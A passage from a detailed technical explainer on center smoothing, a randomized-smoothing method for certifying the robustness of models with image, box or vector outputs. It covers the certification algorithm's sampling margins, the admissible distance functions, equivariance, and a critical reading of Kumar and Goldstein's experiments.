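2. Compute the share of the outputs at x that the ball has to hold, p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + h), where h = ε₁/σ.
3. Add a margin for sampling error: q = p + √(ln(1/α₂) / 2m).
4. Let R be the q-quantile of the distances, the smallest radius that takes in at least a share q of the m outputs.
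5. Return the certified output distance ε₂ = (1 + β)R, which is 3R for the general algorithm.

The formula in step 2 comes from setting the Gaussian probability bound equal to 1/2 + Δ, the share required at x′, and solving for p. For h = 2, increasing Δ from 0 to the default of 0.05 raises p from 97.7% to 98.3%.

Certify needs many more samples than Smooth, but it computes only one distance per output and can then discard the output, so memory is not a problem even for large images.

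### The margin for sampling error

If 98.5% of the sampled outputs lie within some radius of z, the true share may be a little lower. Certify chooses R from the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a radius fixed in advance, does not apply. Kumar and Goldstein instead use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which covers every radius at once. With probability at least 1 − α₂, the sampled share exceeds the true share by at most √(ln(1/α₂) / 2m) at every radius. The true share within R is then more than p, which is q minus this margin.

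The inequality is better known in its two-sided form, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) describes as a confidence band around the whole distribution function. The two-sided margin has ln(2/α₂) in place of ln(1/α₂). Certify can use the smaller, one-sided margin because only an overestimate of the share would make the certificate wrong.

The center doesn't depend on ε₁, so for a fixed noise level, a user can sort one batch of distances and read off certificates for many input radii. All of these certificates rest on the same event, with the same failure probability α₂. Schuchardt and colleagues certified each arrangement of atoms for 1,000 input radii in their work on molecules.

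### How far out the quantile lies

With h = 2 and the default settings, p is 0.9832 and the margin is 0.0016, so q is 0.9849. About 15,000 of the million outputs may lie outside the ball.

With m = 10,000, the margin is ten times larger and q rises to 0.9995. R is then the fifth-largest of the 10,000 distances. Kumar and Goldstein used these settings for a face detector, and Schuchardt and colleagues used them for the largest perturbations of their molecules.

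The fifth-largest distance depends on very rare outputs. If the detector finds no face in five of the 10,000 noisy photographs, those five outputs are at Jaccard distance 1 from the center. R is then 1 and the certified distance is 3, which is useless because no Jaccard distance exceeds 1. With a million samples, R could stay below 1 even if the detector missed the face in 1.5% of the copies.

The loss is smaller if the outputs have no heavy tail. Suppose the base model's output under noise is a single number with a Gaussian distribution and standard deviation 1, and the center is at its mean. For h = 2, the certified distance is about 7.3 with a million samples and 10.5 with 10,000.

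The table gives the shares for several values of h, with Δ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.005. The last column uses an exact binomial bound, explained below, instead of the DKW margin.

| h | Required share p | q, m = 1,000,000 | q, m = 10,000 | q, m = 10,000, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.4% | 73.6% | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| 1.5 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.95% | 98.7% |
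| 2.5 | 99.6% | 99.7% | fails | 99.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | fails | fails | 99.99% |

### The ceiling on h

Certify fails when q is above 1, because no radius can take in more than all of the outputs. The smoothed model can still return its center, but without a certificate. Kumar and Goldstein warn that this happens if h is too high, without giving a figure. Setting q = 1 and solving for h gives

h = Φ⁻¹(1 − √(ln(1/α₂) / 2m)) − Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ).

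At the default Δ and α₂, the limit on h is about 2.8 for a million samples and 2.01 for 10,000. The face detector and molecule experiments went up to h = 2, just inside the 10,000-sample limit. With the two-sided DKW margin, q would have been 1.0005 at h = 2, and both experiments would have failed there.

A larger Δ lowers the maximum h. For the image generator, Kumar and Goldstein used 10,000 samples and h values of 1 and 1.5. If their Δ was 0.08, as seems likely, h = 2 would have been above that maximum.

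The ceiling on h matters because the noise level is ε₁/h. Covering a given input radius with less noise requires a higher h, which gave smaller certified distances in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments. Taking a hundred times as many samples raises the ceiling only from 2.0 to 2.8.

### A tighter margin for a single quantile

The DKW margin is the same at every radius, so it has to be wide enough for a ball that holds half of the outputs, where sampling error is largest. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 1.63 percentage points whether the ball's true share is 50% or 98.3%, although the standard deviation of the observed share is 0.5 points in the first case and 0.13 points in the second.

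A certificate for one input radius needs only one quantile, which we can bound with an exact calculation. Let R be the k-th smallest of the m distances. If the ball of radius R contains an output with probability at most p, then at least k of the m samples fell in a region whose probability is at most p. The chance of this is no greater than the chance of k or more heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. We can therefore choose the smallest k for which that chance is at most α₂.

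For h = 2 and m = 10,000, k is about 9,865, so q is about 0.987. Roughly 135 outputs may lie outside the ball, compared with four under the DKW margin. In the Gaussian example, the certified distance falls from 10.5 to 7.4, nearly as low as Certify's with a million samples. The binomial bound needs about 40,000 samples to match the million-sample q. Computing an answer and its certificate would then take about 60,000 runs of the base model instead of 1.02 million. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

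The DKW margin is very conservative near the ceiling. If 1.7% of outputs lie outside a region, the chance that four or fewer of 10,000 samples fall outside it is below 10⁻⁶⁰, whereas the nominal allowance for this error is 1 in 200.

The exact bound also has a maximum. Even if all m outputs lie within some radius, the true share could be as low as the m-th root of α₂. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this limit for classifiers. For Certify, it would limit h to at most about 3.1 with 10,000 samples and 4.3 with a million.

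None of this is new to randomized smoothing. The standard choice for classifiers is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the same binomial calculation, and Schuchardt and colleagues use it for the classifiers in their own paper. Kumar and Goldstein had also worked with an exact bound earlier, in *Detection as Regression* (Chiang et al., 2020). That paper certified object detectors by taking the median of each box coordinate over noisy copies of a photograph. It used a binomial formula to choose which of 2,000 sorted values would serve as a limit, at a confidence of 99.999%.

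The DKW inequality is better suited to certificates that depend on the whole distribution of a classifier's confidence scores, as in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which Kumar and Goldstein wrote with Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. It is also convenient for certifying many input radii from one batch, though the binomial bound can still do better at high h. If a user splits α₂ equally among 1,000 input radii, the exact q for h = 2 and m = 10,000 is still only about 0.989.

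### What the 99% refers to

Kumar and Goldstein add the two failure probabilities, α₁ = 0.005 for Smooth and α₂ = 0.005 for Certify, and state that the guarantee holds with probability 0.99 for all x′ within the input radius. Their proof supports a slightly weaker statement. Read literally, the guarantee means that a single successful draw of noise at x makes the bound hold for every x′ at once, but the output at x′ comes from a new run of Smooth with its own random noise.

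At the clean input, Certify's batch of samples gives too small an R with probability at most α₂. If R is large enough, the ball around z holds more than 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at every x′ simultaneously. The proof also requires the run of Smooth at x′ to succeed, and that run fails with probability at most α₁. The run at x doesn't have to succeed, because a badly placed center there makes R larger but leaves the certificate valid.

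The safest reading is that the guarantee applies to one fixed x′ at a time. If x′ is any point within the input radius, chosen before the whole procedure is run, the chance of an output more than ε₂ away is at most 1%. Figueiredo and colleagues state the guarantee for their own smoothing method in the same order, fixing the perturbation first and then taking the probability over the noise at the perturbed input.

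Cohen and colleagues' certificate for classifiers covers all x′ at once because it concerns the ideal smoothed classifier, whose output involves no sampling. Center smoothing instead certifies the sampled output that a user would see.

Protecting against an attacker who makes many attempts doesn't change the certified distance and only makes the test in Smooth stricter. To keep the total risk over a million runs at 0.005, Smooth must use α₁ = 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each run. This raises Δ₁, its allowance for sampling error, from 0.017 to 0.031, which is still below the default Δ of 0.05. The chosen ball must then hold at least 48.1% of the second batch instead of 46.7%, so the model would abstain somewhat more often.

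When the model abstains at x′, there is no output to compare, so the guarantee does not apply. The proof limits the probability that Smooth both passes its test at x′ and returns an output that is too far away. If the model abstained on 90% of its runs at some x′, as many as 5% of the answers it did return could break the bound without contradicting the theorem. This hardly matters at the default settings, where abstentions are rare, but it is a real gap in the guarantee at the smallest permitted sample sizes.

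### Other kinds of perturbation

Certify depends on Gaussian noise only through the formula for p. Any other way of randomizing the input will work, as long as the share of outputs in a ball before a perturbation gives a known lower bound on the share after it. We then choose p so that this lower bound equals 1/2 + Δ, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Schuchardt and colleagues describe this approach for center smoothing and several other smoothing methods. They list Laplace noise for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, and random bit flips for inputs made of zeros and ones. The noise can also be confined to particular directions, as when Peychev and colleagues vary a single attribute of a face.

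Laplace noise makes a simple example. If its scale is b and the absolute changes to the input sum to at most ε₁, the probability density of any noisy input grows by a factor of at most exp(ε₁/b). The share of outputs outside the ball can grow by no more than the same factor. To keep it below 1/2 − Δ at x′, it must be below (1/2 − Δ)·exp(−ε₁/b) at x, so

p = 1 − (1/2 − Δ)·exp(−ε₁/b).

Schuchardt and colleagues also suggest certifying image reconstruction networks against patch attacks, in which the attacker may change every pixel inside a small square by any amount. A printed sticker on a road sign is one example. Gaussian smoothing works poorly against these attacks because even a change confined to a small patch can have a large Euclidean length.

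The suggestion builds on Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, who protect classifiers by hiding most of the image instead of adding noise. The base model sees only one vertical band of pixels at a time. In an image w pixels wide there are w possible bands, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch a pixels wide touches a + s − 1 of them if each band is s pixels wide. The attacker has no influence on the outputs from the other bands, so the share of outputs inside any ball changes by at most (a + s − 1)/w. For center smoothing, this gives

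p = 1/2 + Δ + (a + s − 1)/w.

There are so few bands that a program can run the base model on all of them. This eliminates sampling error, so Δ and the margin in step 3 are both zero and the guarantee holds with certainty. For example, in an image 32 pixels wide with bands 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 of the 32 bands. The ball must therefore hold more than 75% of the outputs, so R is the 25th smallest of the 32 distances. Computing both the answer and its certificate takes a total of 32 runs of the base model.

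The base model has to produce a similar output from almost any narrow strip of the image, which is difficult. Classifiers can do this to some extent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right on 83.8% of test images, and both right and certified against 5-by-5-pixel patches on 57.6%. Reconstructing a whole picture from one strip is much harder, and reconstructions from different strips could easily differ so much that R would be too large to be useful. Schuchardt and colleagues offer the combination only as an example of their recipe, and their experiments are on point clouds, molecules and graphs.

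## Distances the proof accepts

Kumar and Goldstein define center smoothing for outputs in a metric space, but their proof uses only two of a metric's properties, the triangle inequality and symmetry. Symmetry matters because the ball around f̄(x′) bounds the distance from f̄(x′) to the shared output y, while the triangle inequality uses the distance from y to f̄(x′).

The proof does not require two outputs at distance zero to be identical, so it also covers pseudometrics, which are like metrics except that the distance between different outputs can be zero. Several common image distances are pseudometrics. Total variation distance, for example, depends only on contrasts between neighboring pixels, so it is zero between a picture and a uniformly brighter copy. If a picture is a center of the smallest ball, so is every uniformly brighter or darker copy, and the ideal smoothed model may return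 any of them. The sampled version returns one of the pictures that the base model produced, so it can't return a brightness that none of those pictures had.

### Distances that depend on the order

Some useful distances are not symmetric. One is the area of box a that box b does not cover. If a has an area of 100 and b is a box inside it with an area of 60, the distance is 40 from a to b and 0 from b to a. The triangle inequality still holds because, for any third box c, every point of a outside c is either outside b or in the part of b outside c.

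Kumar and Goldstein repair such distances by taking the sum or the maximum of the two directions. Write D(a, b) for the maximum. Then

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≤ D(a, b) + D(b, c),

and d(c, a) has the same limit, so D obeys the triangle inequality. For the sum, we add the inequalities for the two directions. Either version also bounds the change in each direction separately. The maximum is better for that purpose because it is never larger than the sum.

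### A relaxed triangle inequality

The triangle inequality itself may fail, as long as it fails by no more than a constant factor γ:

d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)).

A true metric has γ = 1. The standard example with a larger γ is squared Euclidean distance, which violates the ordinary triangle inequality. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) illustrates this with the points 0, 1 and 2, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4 but the squared distances of the two steps through 1 add up to 2. So γ must be at least 2. This is always enough, because for steps of length u and v, 2u² + 2v² exceeds (u + v)² by (u − v)², which is never negative.

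The proof for the sampled center uses the triangle inequality twice, and each use introduces a factor of γ. The first use shows that some sampled output is a good enough center. Two outputs inside the smallest ball that holds half of the sample can now be 2γ radii apart instead of two, so the approximation factor β rises from 2 to 2γ. The second use is the step through the overlap of the two balls:

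d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ γ(R + 2γ·r_Δ(x′)) ≤ γ(1 + 2γ)R.

This bound is 3R for γ = 1 and 10R for γ = 2. The bound for the ideal center uses only the second step and is 2γR, or 4R for γ = 2.

The table applies this to five distances that Kumar and Goldstein discuss.

| Distance | Different outputs at distance zero | γ | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | none, for boxes | 1 | 3R |
| Total variation | images that differ by a uniform change in brightness | 1 | 3R |
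| Angular | vectors that point the same way | 1 | 3R |
| Cosine | vectors that point the same way | 2 | 10R |
| LPIPS | images with the same weighted features | 2 | 10R |

### Boxes and other sets

The Jaccard distance between sets A and B is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where |A| is the number of elements in A, or its area if A is a region. Computer vision researchers call this ratio intersection over union. If we shift a 10-by-10 box sideways by 2, the old and new boxes share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so the distance between them is 1 − 80/120 = 1/3.

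Kumar and Goldstein count the overlap as zero whenever a face detector returns no box, but the ratio is 0/0 when both outputs are empty. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, sets it to 1, so the distance is 0. If the detector correctly finds nothing in almost every noisy copy of a photograph without a face, Kosub's convention gives a certified distance of 0. Counting the overlap as zero would give R = 1 and a useless certificate of 3.

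The Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality, though this isn't obvious because each pair of sets has its own denominator. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, build on a short proof that Gilbert published in 1972. To show that going from A to B through C is no shorter than going directly, let T be the total area that the three sets cover. The direct distance is 1 − |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, and replacing |A ∪ B| with T can only increase it, so it is at most (T − |A ∩ B|)/T. Each of the other two distances is the area in exactly one of the two sets divided by the area of their union, and replacing that denominator with T can only decrease it.

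We then only need to check that every point in the total area but outside A ∩ B lies in exactly one of A and C, or in exactly one of C and B. Such a point is missing from A or from B. If C contains it, the point is in C but not in whichever set lacks it. If C doesn't contain it, A or B must, so the point is in that set but not in C.

Small changes to the Jaccard distance can make it violate even the relaxed triangle inequality. Suppose we cap set sizes at 10, and take two sets of 10 objects with 5 in common. Their union has 15 objects but counts as 10, so its distance to each set is 0, although the distance between the two sets is 0.5. No value of γ can fix this, because γ multiplies the sum of the two distances to the union, which is 0. Kosub gives capped sizes as one of the cases where the standard formula fails, and proves that a version based on the elements in exactly one of the two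 sets still works.

### Images and vectors

The total variation distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels in the image left after subtracting one from the other. Statisticians use the same name for an unrelated distance between probability distributions. For rows of three pixels, the distance from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) is 2, one for each side of the bright pixel, and the distance from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) is 0. The triangle inequality holds because it holds for absolute values, so γ is 1.

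The scale depends on the size of the image. Kumar and Goldstein give 1,458 as the largest possible distance between two gray images of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and 5,766 for color images of 32 by 32. But their formula allows twice as much, 2,916 and 11,532. A checkerboard and its negative reach these larger values because their difference alternates between 1 and −1, so it changes by 2 between neighboring pixels.

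Angular distance is the angle between two vectors divided by 180°, which gives a number from 0 to 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, so their distance is 0.25. Length doesn't affect the distance, so (1, 1) and (5, 5) are at distance 0. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) includes a proof of the triangle inequality and notes that the distance becomes a metric if all positive multiples of a vector count as one object.

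Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0.29 at 45° and 1 at 90°, so it breaks the triangle inequality: two steps of 45° add up to 0.59, while the direct distance is 1. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains that any function of the angle that is zero at zero and curves upward there breaks the inequality, and 1 − cos θ is such a function. For two equal steps, the ratio of the direct distance to the sum of the steps approaches 2 as the angle shrinks.

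### LPIPS

Pixel-by-pixel distances agree poorly with human judgment. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a short Euclidean distance. They proposed LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network trained for another task, such as recognizing objects. At each position in several layers, LPIPS rescales each image's vector of activations to length 1. It then adds up the squared differences between the two images' vectors, using a learned weight for each channel and averaging over positions.

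To test learned distances, Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted image patches looked closer to the original. Averaged over six test sets, the learned distances agreed with people's answers about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for both Euclidean distance and structural similarity. A person would agree with other people's answers about 74% of the time.

If φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature vectors of two images and wᵢ are the weights, Kumar and Goldstein write the distance as

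d(I₁, I₂) = Σᵢ wᵢ(φ₁ᵢ − φ₂ᵢ)².

With weights 1 and 0.25, the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are at distance 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32. Zhang and colleagues don't allow negative weights, so we can multiply each feature by √wᵢ and get an ordinary squared Euclidean distance, for which γ = 2.

In one version that Zhang and colleagues examined, about half of the weights were zero, so differences in those channels don't affect the distance, but the proof still holds. More generally, for any function that turns outputs into feature vectors, the distance between the vectors can be used as a distance between the outputs, with the same γ.

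### Nine times R instead of ten

For LPIPS and cosine distance, the factor of 10 is slightly larger than necessary. Cosine distance, like LPIPS, can be written as a squared Euclidean distance, because for vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − u·v), which is twice their cosine distance. *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) uses this identity to show that the square root of cosine distance does obey the triangle inequality.

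So we can certify the square root, for which γ is 1, and square the result. Taking square roots doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so Smooth picks the same output from the same samples, and the quantile Certify computes becomes √R. The certificate for the square root is 3√R, and squaring it gives a bound of 9R on the original distance.

The saving comes from a sharper inequality for squared distances. If the two steps of a detour have squared lengths u and v, the relaxed inequality bounds the direct squared distance by 2(u + v), but *A generalized metric-type structure with some applications* (2022) notes that (√u + √v)² is a tighter limit. In the last step of the proof, u is R and v is up to 4R, so the limits are 10R and 9R respectively. The two limits are equal when u = v, so the ideal center's bound is 4R with either one.

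Kumar and Goldstein used 10R for their image generator. By this calculation, all their LPIPS certificates could be 10% smaller without new samples. The same shortcut works for mean squared error between images.

For cosine distance, certifying the angle gives an even tighter bound. If R corresponds to an angle θ, the angle between the two outputs is at most 3θ, so their cosine distance is at most 1 − cos 3θ when 3θ is below 180°. For R = 0.05, this gives 0.42, compared with 0.45 from certifying the square root of the distance and 0.5 from the relaxed inequality. For R = 0.2, the three bounds are 1.35, 1.8 and 2.0, the last of which is useless because cosine distance never exceeds 2.

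### Rotating the input rotates the output

The choice of distance also determines which of the base model's symmetries the smoothed model keeps. If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, so the forces a network predicts should rotate too. A network with this property is called equivariant to rotation. Schuchardt and colleagues proved that center smoothing preserves equivariance to any transformation that leaves all distances between outputs unchanged, as long as the noise has the same symmetry. Gaussian noise with equal strength in every direction meets this condition for rotations, reflections and reorderings of the coordinates.

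Rotating the input rotates the whole distribution of noisy outputs. Rotation preserves distances, so the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs rotates with them, and so does its center. In the sampled version, the center also rotates, because rotating all the outputs doesn't change which of them has the smallest median distance to the others. This requires rotating the noise as well, so two runs with fresh noise match only in their probabilities.

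Taking the median of each coordinate separately, another common way to combine noisy outputs, doesn't have this property. If three equally likely outputs are the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). But if we rotate the points by 45°, take the median and rotate it back, we get (0.5, 0.5), so the median depends on the direction of the axes. The smallest ball that holds two of the three points has its center at (0, 0.5), and this center rotates with the points. Averages do too, but certifying them requires limits on the outputs.

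Equivariance has one exception for the ideal center. If half of the outputs are a vector v and half are −v, a half turn swaps them and leaves the distribution unchanged. The ideal model must then return the same vector as before, although equivariance requires the opposite one. The proof by Schuchardt and colleagues covers only cases where the smallest ball is unique.

Equivariance extends the certificate to some very large changes. Suppose an attacker moves the atoms of a molecule slightly and then turns the whole molecule upside down. Its coordinates may be far outside the input radius, but turning the predicted forces back gives the prediction for the slightly altered molecule in its original orientation, which the certificate already covers.

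## Results on images and generative models

Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on a face detector, an image generator, and two kinds of network that return small images. They wanted to cover many kinds of output, so they put less effort into the quality of the networks.

| Base model | What the attacker changes | Distance | Input radius ε₁ | h | Outputs per batch in Smooth | Outputs in Certify |
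|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | a photograph | Jaccard | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Image generator | 128 latent variables | LPIPS | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 and 1.5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Autoencoders | an image | total variation | 0.2 to 1.0 | 1.5 and 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reconstruction networks | 256 measurements | total variation | 0.2 to 1.0 | 1.5 and 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

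The paper presents most of its results as curves and states only a few values in words. Each point on a curve is a median over fifty randomly chosen test inputs. Some curves show the certified output distance, and others show the smoothing error, which is the distance between the base model's output and the smoothed model's output on the same clean input. A median describes a typical input, but up to 24 of the fifty inputs could have useless certificates without changing it.

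### Face boxes

The face detector was MTCNN, a network that other researchers had trained, and the test photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Most recognition systems detect a face before identifying it, so an attacker can try to avoid recognition by shifting the detector's bounding box or making it disappear.

At h = 2, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2 for every input radius from 0.1 to 0.5. For a typical photograph, the boxes before and after any perturbation within these radii therefore share at least 80% of the area they cover together. A box that slides sideways reaches this limit after moving a ninth of its width. Because 0.2 is a limit on the median, up to half of the photographs could have weaker guarantees. Kumar and Goldstein describe the 80% as the overlap of "even the worst bounding box", which is true of the worst perturbation of a typical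 photograph but not necessarily of every photograph.

The result also shows that the detector is steady under noise. A certificate below 0.2 requires R, here the fifth-largest of 10,000 distances, to be below 0.067. So for at least half of the photographs, all but at most four of the noisy copies produced a box that overlapped the central one by more than 93%.

The certificates were larger at h = 1, even though the ball then has to contain only about 89% of the sampled outputs instead of 99.95%. The noise is twice as strong for the same input radius, and the wider scatter of the boxes evidently increased the certificates more than the lower percentage reduced them.

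### An image generator

BigGAN is a generative network that turns a list of 128 numbers, its latent variables, into a picture. The version in this experiment was trained on ImageNet and produced 128-by-128-pixel color pictures. The attacker tries to get a very different picture by slightly changing the latent variables. Since a user would care how different the pictures look, Kumar and Goldstein measured the change by LPIPS, for which their certificate is 10R.

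The smoothing error was low, and the smoothed pictures looked much like the originals. The certified distance rose faster with the input radius than in the other experiments. Kumar and Goldstein attribute this to the factor of 10. The comparison is hard to interpret because LPIPS, total variation and Jaccard distance have different scales.

The input radii are also very small. A vector of 128 independent standard Gaussian numbers, the usual input for BigGAN, typically has a Euclidean length of about 11. The certificates cover perturbations of at most 0.05, less than half a percent of that length. Kumar and Goldstein attribute the small radii to the small number of input dimensions. This can't be the whole explanation, because their reconstruction networks take only 256 numbers and have certificates for radii up to 1. The reconstruction networks' inputs may be on a larger scale, but the generator's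 sensitivity and the factor of 10 probably matter too.

The conference paper and the longer version with appendices both give a sampling margin of 0.8 for this experiment, which is impossible. The intended value is probably 0.08. With that margin, the smoothed model would abstain only about once in 10,000 runs when the chosen ball actually holds half of the outputs. The ball used for the certificate would have to hold about 90% of the sampled outputs at h = 1 and 97% at h = 1.5.

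### Autoencoders and random measurements

For the total variation experiments, Kumar and Goldstein trained their own simple networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains gray images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels.

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from that list. Here the list had 256 numbers, compared with 784 pixel values in an MNIST image and 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker perturbs the original image, and the certificate bounds how far the rebuilt image can move.

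The reconstruction networks solve a simplified version of the MRI problem. Each of the 256 measurements is a sum of all the pixel values with random Gaussian weights. Many different images fit the same measurements, so the network has to rely on what it has learned about digits or photographs. It first applies the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix to get the image of smallest Euclidean length that fits the measurements. An autoencoder then turns this rough image into a plausible one. As in the MRI attack, the attacker changes the measurements rather than the picture.

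The certified distance and the smoothing error both rose with the input radius, and the certified distance was smaller at h = 2 than at h = 1.5. Kumar and Goldstein repeated the experiments with angular distance and found similar trends for all four combinations of network and data.

The noise in these experiments is heavy. At an input radius of 1 and h = 2, the noise level is 0.5, so the noise on an MNIST image has a typical length of 14. The digit that the autoencoder has to recover has a length of only about 9 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

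Kumar and Goldstein trained base models at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and smoothed each one with its training noise level. These levels match input radii from 0.2 to 1.0 at h = 2. At h = 1.5, the same radii require noise levels from 0.13 to 0.67, so that part of the experiment must differ from the printed description.

### The comparison with mean smoothing

On the same four combinations, Kumar and Goldstein also certified Euclidean distance at h = 2 and compared the results with the worst-case bound for mean smoothing. That bound is 0.68 times the square root of the number of output values, or 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10. The certificates from center smoothing were smaller than this bound at every input radius.

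These bounds are easy to improve on. Two randomly chosen MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart, and two CIFAR-10 photographs about 19 apart. A certificate just under 19.04 would still not rule out an attack that replaces one MNIST digit with another. To be useful on MNIST, a certificate has to be well below 10, which means R has to be well below 3.3.

The comparison also covers only one value of h. The bound for the average depends on the input radius and the noise level only through their ratio, so at h = 2 it is the same for every input radius. At h = 0.5, it would fall to 5.5 for MNIST and 10.9 for CIFAR-10, but this would require four times as much noise for the same input radius and would probably make the average blurrier. A fairer comparison would choose the best noise level for each method and compare image quality as well as the bounds.

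### What the smoothing error leaves out

In every experiment, the median smoothing error was well below the median certified distance, and Kumar and Goldstein conclude that smoothing doesn't significantly degrade the base model. However, the error would almost always be smaller than the certified distance, because the ball of radius R around the center contains most of the noisy outputs and usually the clean output as well. When it contains the clean output, the smoothing error is at most R, which is a third of the certified distance, or a tenth for LPIPS. If the certified distance is large, the smoothing error can be well below it and still be large enough to bother a user.

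The pictures are better evidence. For most of the faces Kumar and Goldstein show, the smoothed model's box covers the base model's box almost perfectly.

For the autoencoders and reconstruction networks, the smoothing error also omits any accuracy lost in training. A network trained to handle a noise level of 0.5 may reconstruct clean images less accurately than an ordinary network, but the smoothing error compares the smoothed model only with its own base model. Measuring this drop in accuracy would require comparing the smoothed output with the true image, and Kumar and Goldstein don't report that comparison.

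### The effects of h and of noise in training

In all the experiments, a higher h gave a smaller certificate for the same input radius. Kumar and Goldstein suggest this is because the noise is weaker, which brings the outputs closer together. A higher h also requires the ball to hold a larger share of the outputs, which on its own would make the certificate larger.

A simple calculation shows why weaker noise tends to give a smaller certificate. Suppose the outputs move in proportion to the noise, and the center lies in the middle of them. If the outputs vary in one direction, the certificate at the default settings is 20% smaller at h = 2 than at h = 1. If they vary equally in 100 independent directions, it is 46% smaller. In 100 directions, nearly all of the outputs lie at about the same distance from the middle, so a ball that holds 98.5% of them is only slightly larger than one that holds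 87%. Images usually vary in many directions, so raising h should shrink their certificates, up to the point where Certify fails.

Kumar and Goldstein also repeated the total variation experiments with base models trained without noise. The certified distances and smoothing errors both became worse, though the certificates were still nontrivial. A network that has learned to remove noise returns similar images for all the noisy copies, so R is smaller. Without this training, the network may reproduce some of the noise as if it were part of the picture.

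Neither the face detector nor the generator had extra training with noise. This probably matters less for the generator. If its latent variables are standard Gaussian numbers, adding a little Gaussian noise to them produces values that look like any other input, whereas adding noise to a photograph produces an image unlike those in an ordinary training set.

### Super-resolution and segmentation

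A super-resolution network turns a small, coarse picture into a larger, more detailed one. In the first version of their paper, Kumar and Goldstein listed super-resolution among the tasks that need this kind of certificate, but they didn't test it. They cite earlier attacks that distorted the enlarged pictures, and such distortion can harm any later task that relies on the pictures.

A network that enlarges a color picture from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256 takes 12,288 numbers and returns 196,608. To certify it, we would add noise to the small picture and measure distances between the enlarged ones. The input radius would limit the attacker's change to the small picture. The worst-case bound for mean smoothing grows with the square root of the number of output values, so it would be four times as large for this network as for one whose output is the same size as its input. The formula for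 center smoothing doesn't depend on the number of output values.

This doesn't guarantee a small certificate, because R depends on how much the enlarged pictures differ. A super-resolution network has to add details that are missing from the small picture. If it turns noise into fine texture, each noisy copy may produce a different texture, and the outputs could be far apart pixel by pixel even if they look alike. Training with noise should help, and so might a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, although its certificate would be 10R instead of 3R. The large outputs would also require Smooth-HD, since 10,000 of them contain almost two billion numbers.

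Kumar and Goldstein also suggest using center smoothing for segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. In 2021, Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev published a method that certifies each pixel's category separately. According to Kumar and Goldstein, the uncertainty of the separate certificates adds up, so large images often have some pixels whose category remains ambiguous. Center smoothing could instead certify the overlap between the regions that the network marks before and after a perturbation, but Kumar and Goldstein didn't test this either.

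### Smoothing for MRI reconstruction

Two years after center smoothing appeared, researchers still disagreed about how much smoothing helps with reconstruction. *SMUG* (2023) says it "remains elusive" whether randomized smoothing makes image reconstructors more robust, including MoDL, an MRI network that refines its image over a fixed number of steps. A preliminary study had smoothed a whole reconstruction network by averaging its outputs for many noisy copies of the measurements. This is mean smoothing, so it has the same worst-case bound as the averages in Kumar and Goldstein's comparison.

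*SMUG* also reports failures that occur without an attacker's perturbation. MoDL's reconstruction of a clean scan became unstable when the scanner supplied 50% of the measurements instead of 25%, and also when the network ran for 16 steps instead of 8. A center smoothing certificate wouldn't cover either change, because it applies to one fixed network and to small changes in one fixed set of measurements.

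### Training for robustness without a certificate

In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) train a network to recover the clean image from measurements with fresh Gaussian noise added, a method called jittering. Kumar and Goldstein train their base models with noise in much the same way, but Krainovic and colleagues then use the trained network directly, so it runs once per image instead of the thousands of times center smoothing requires.

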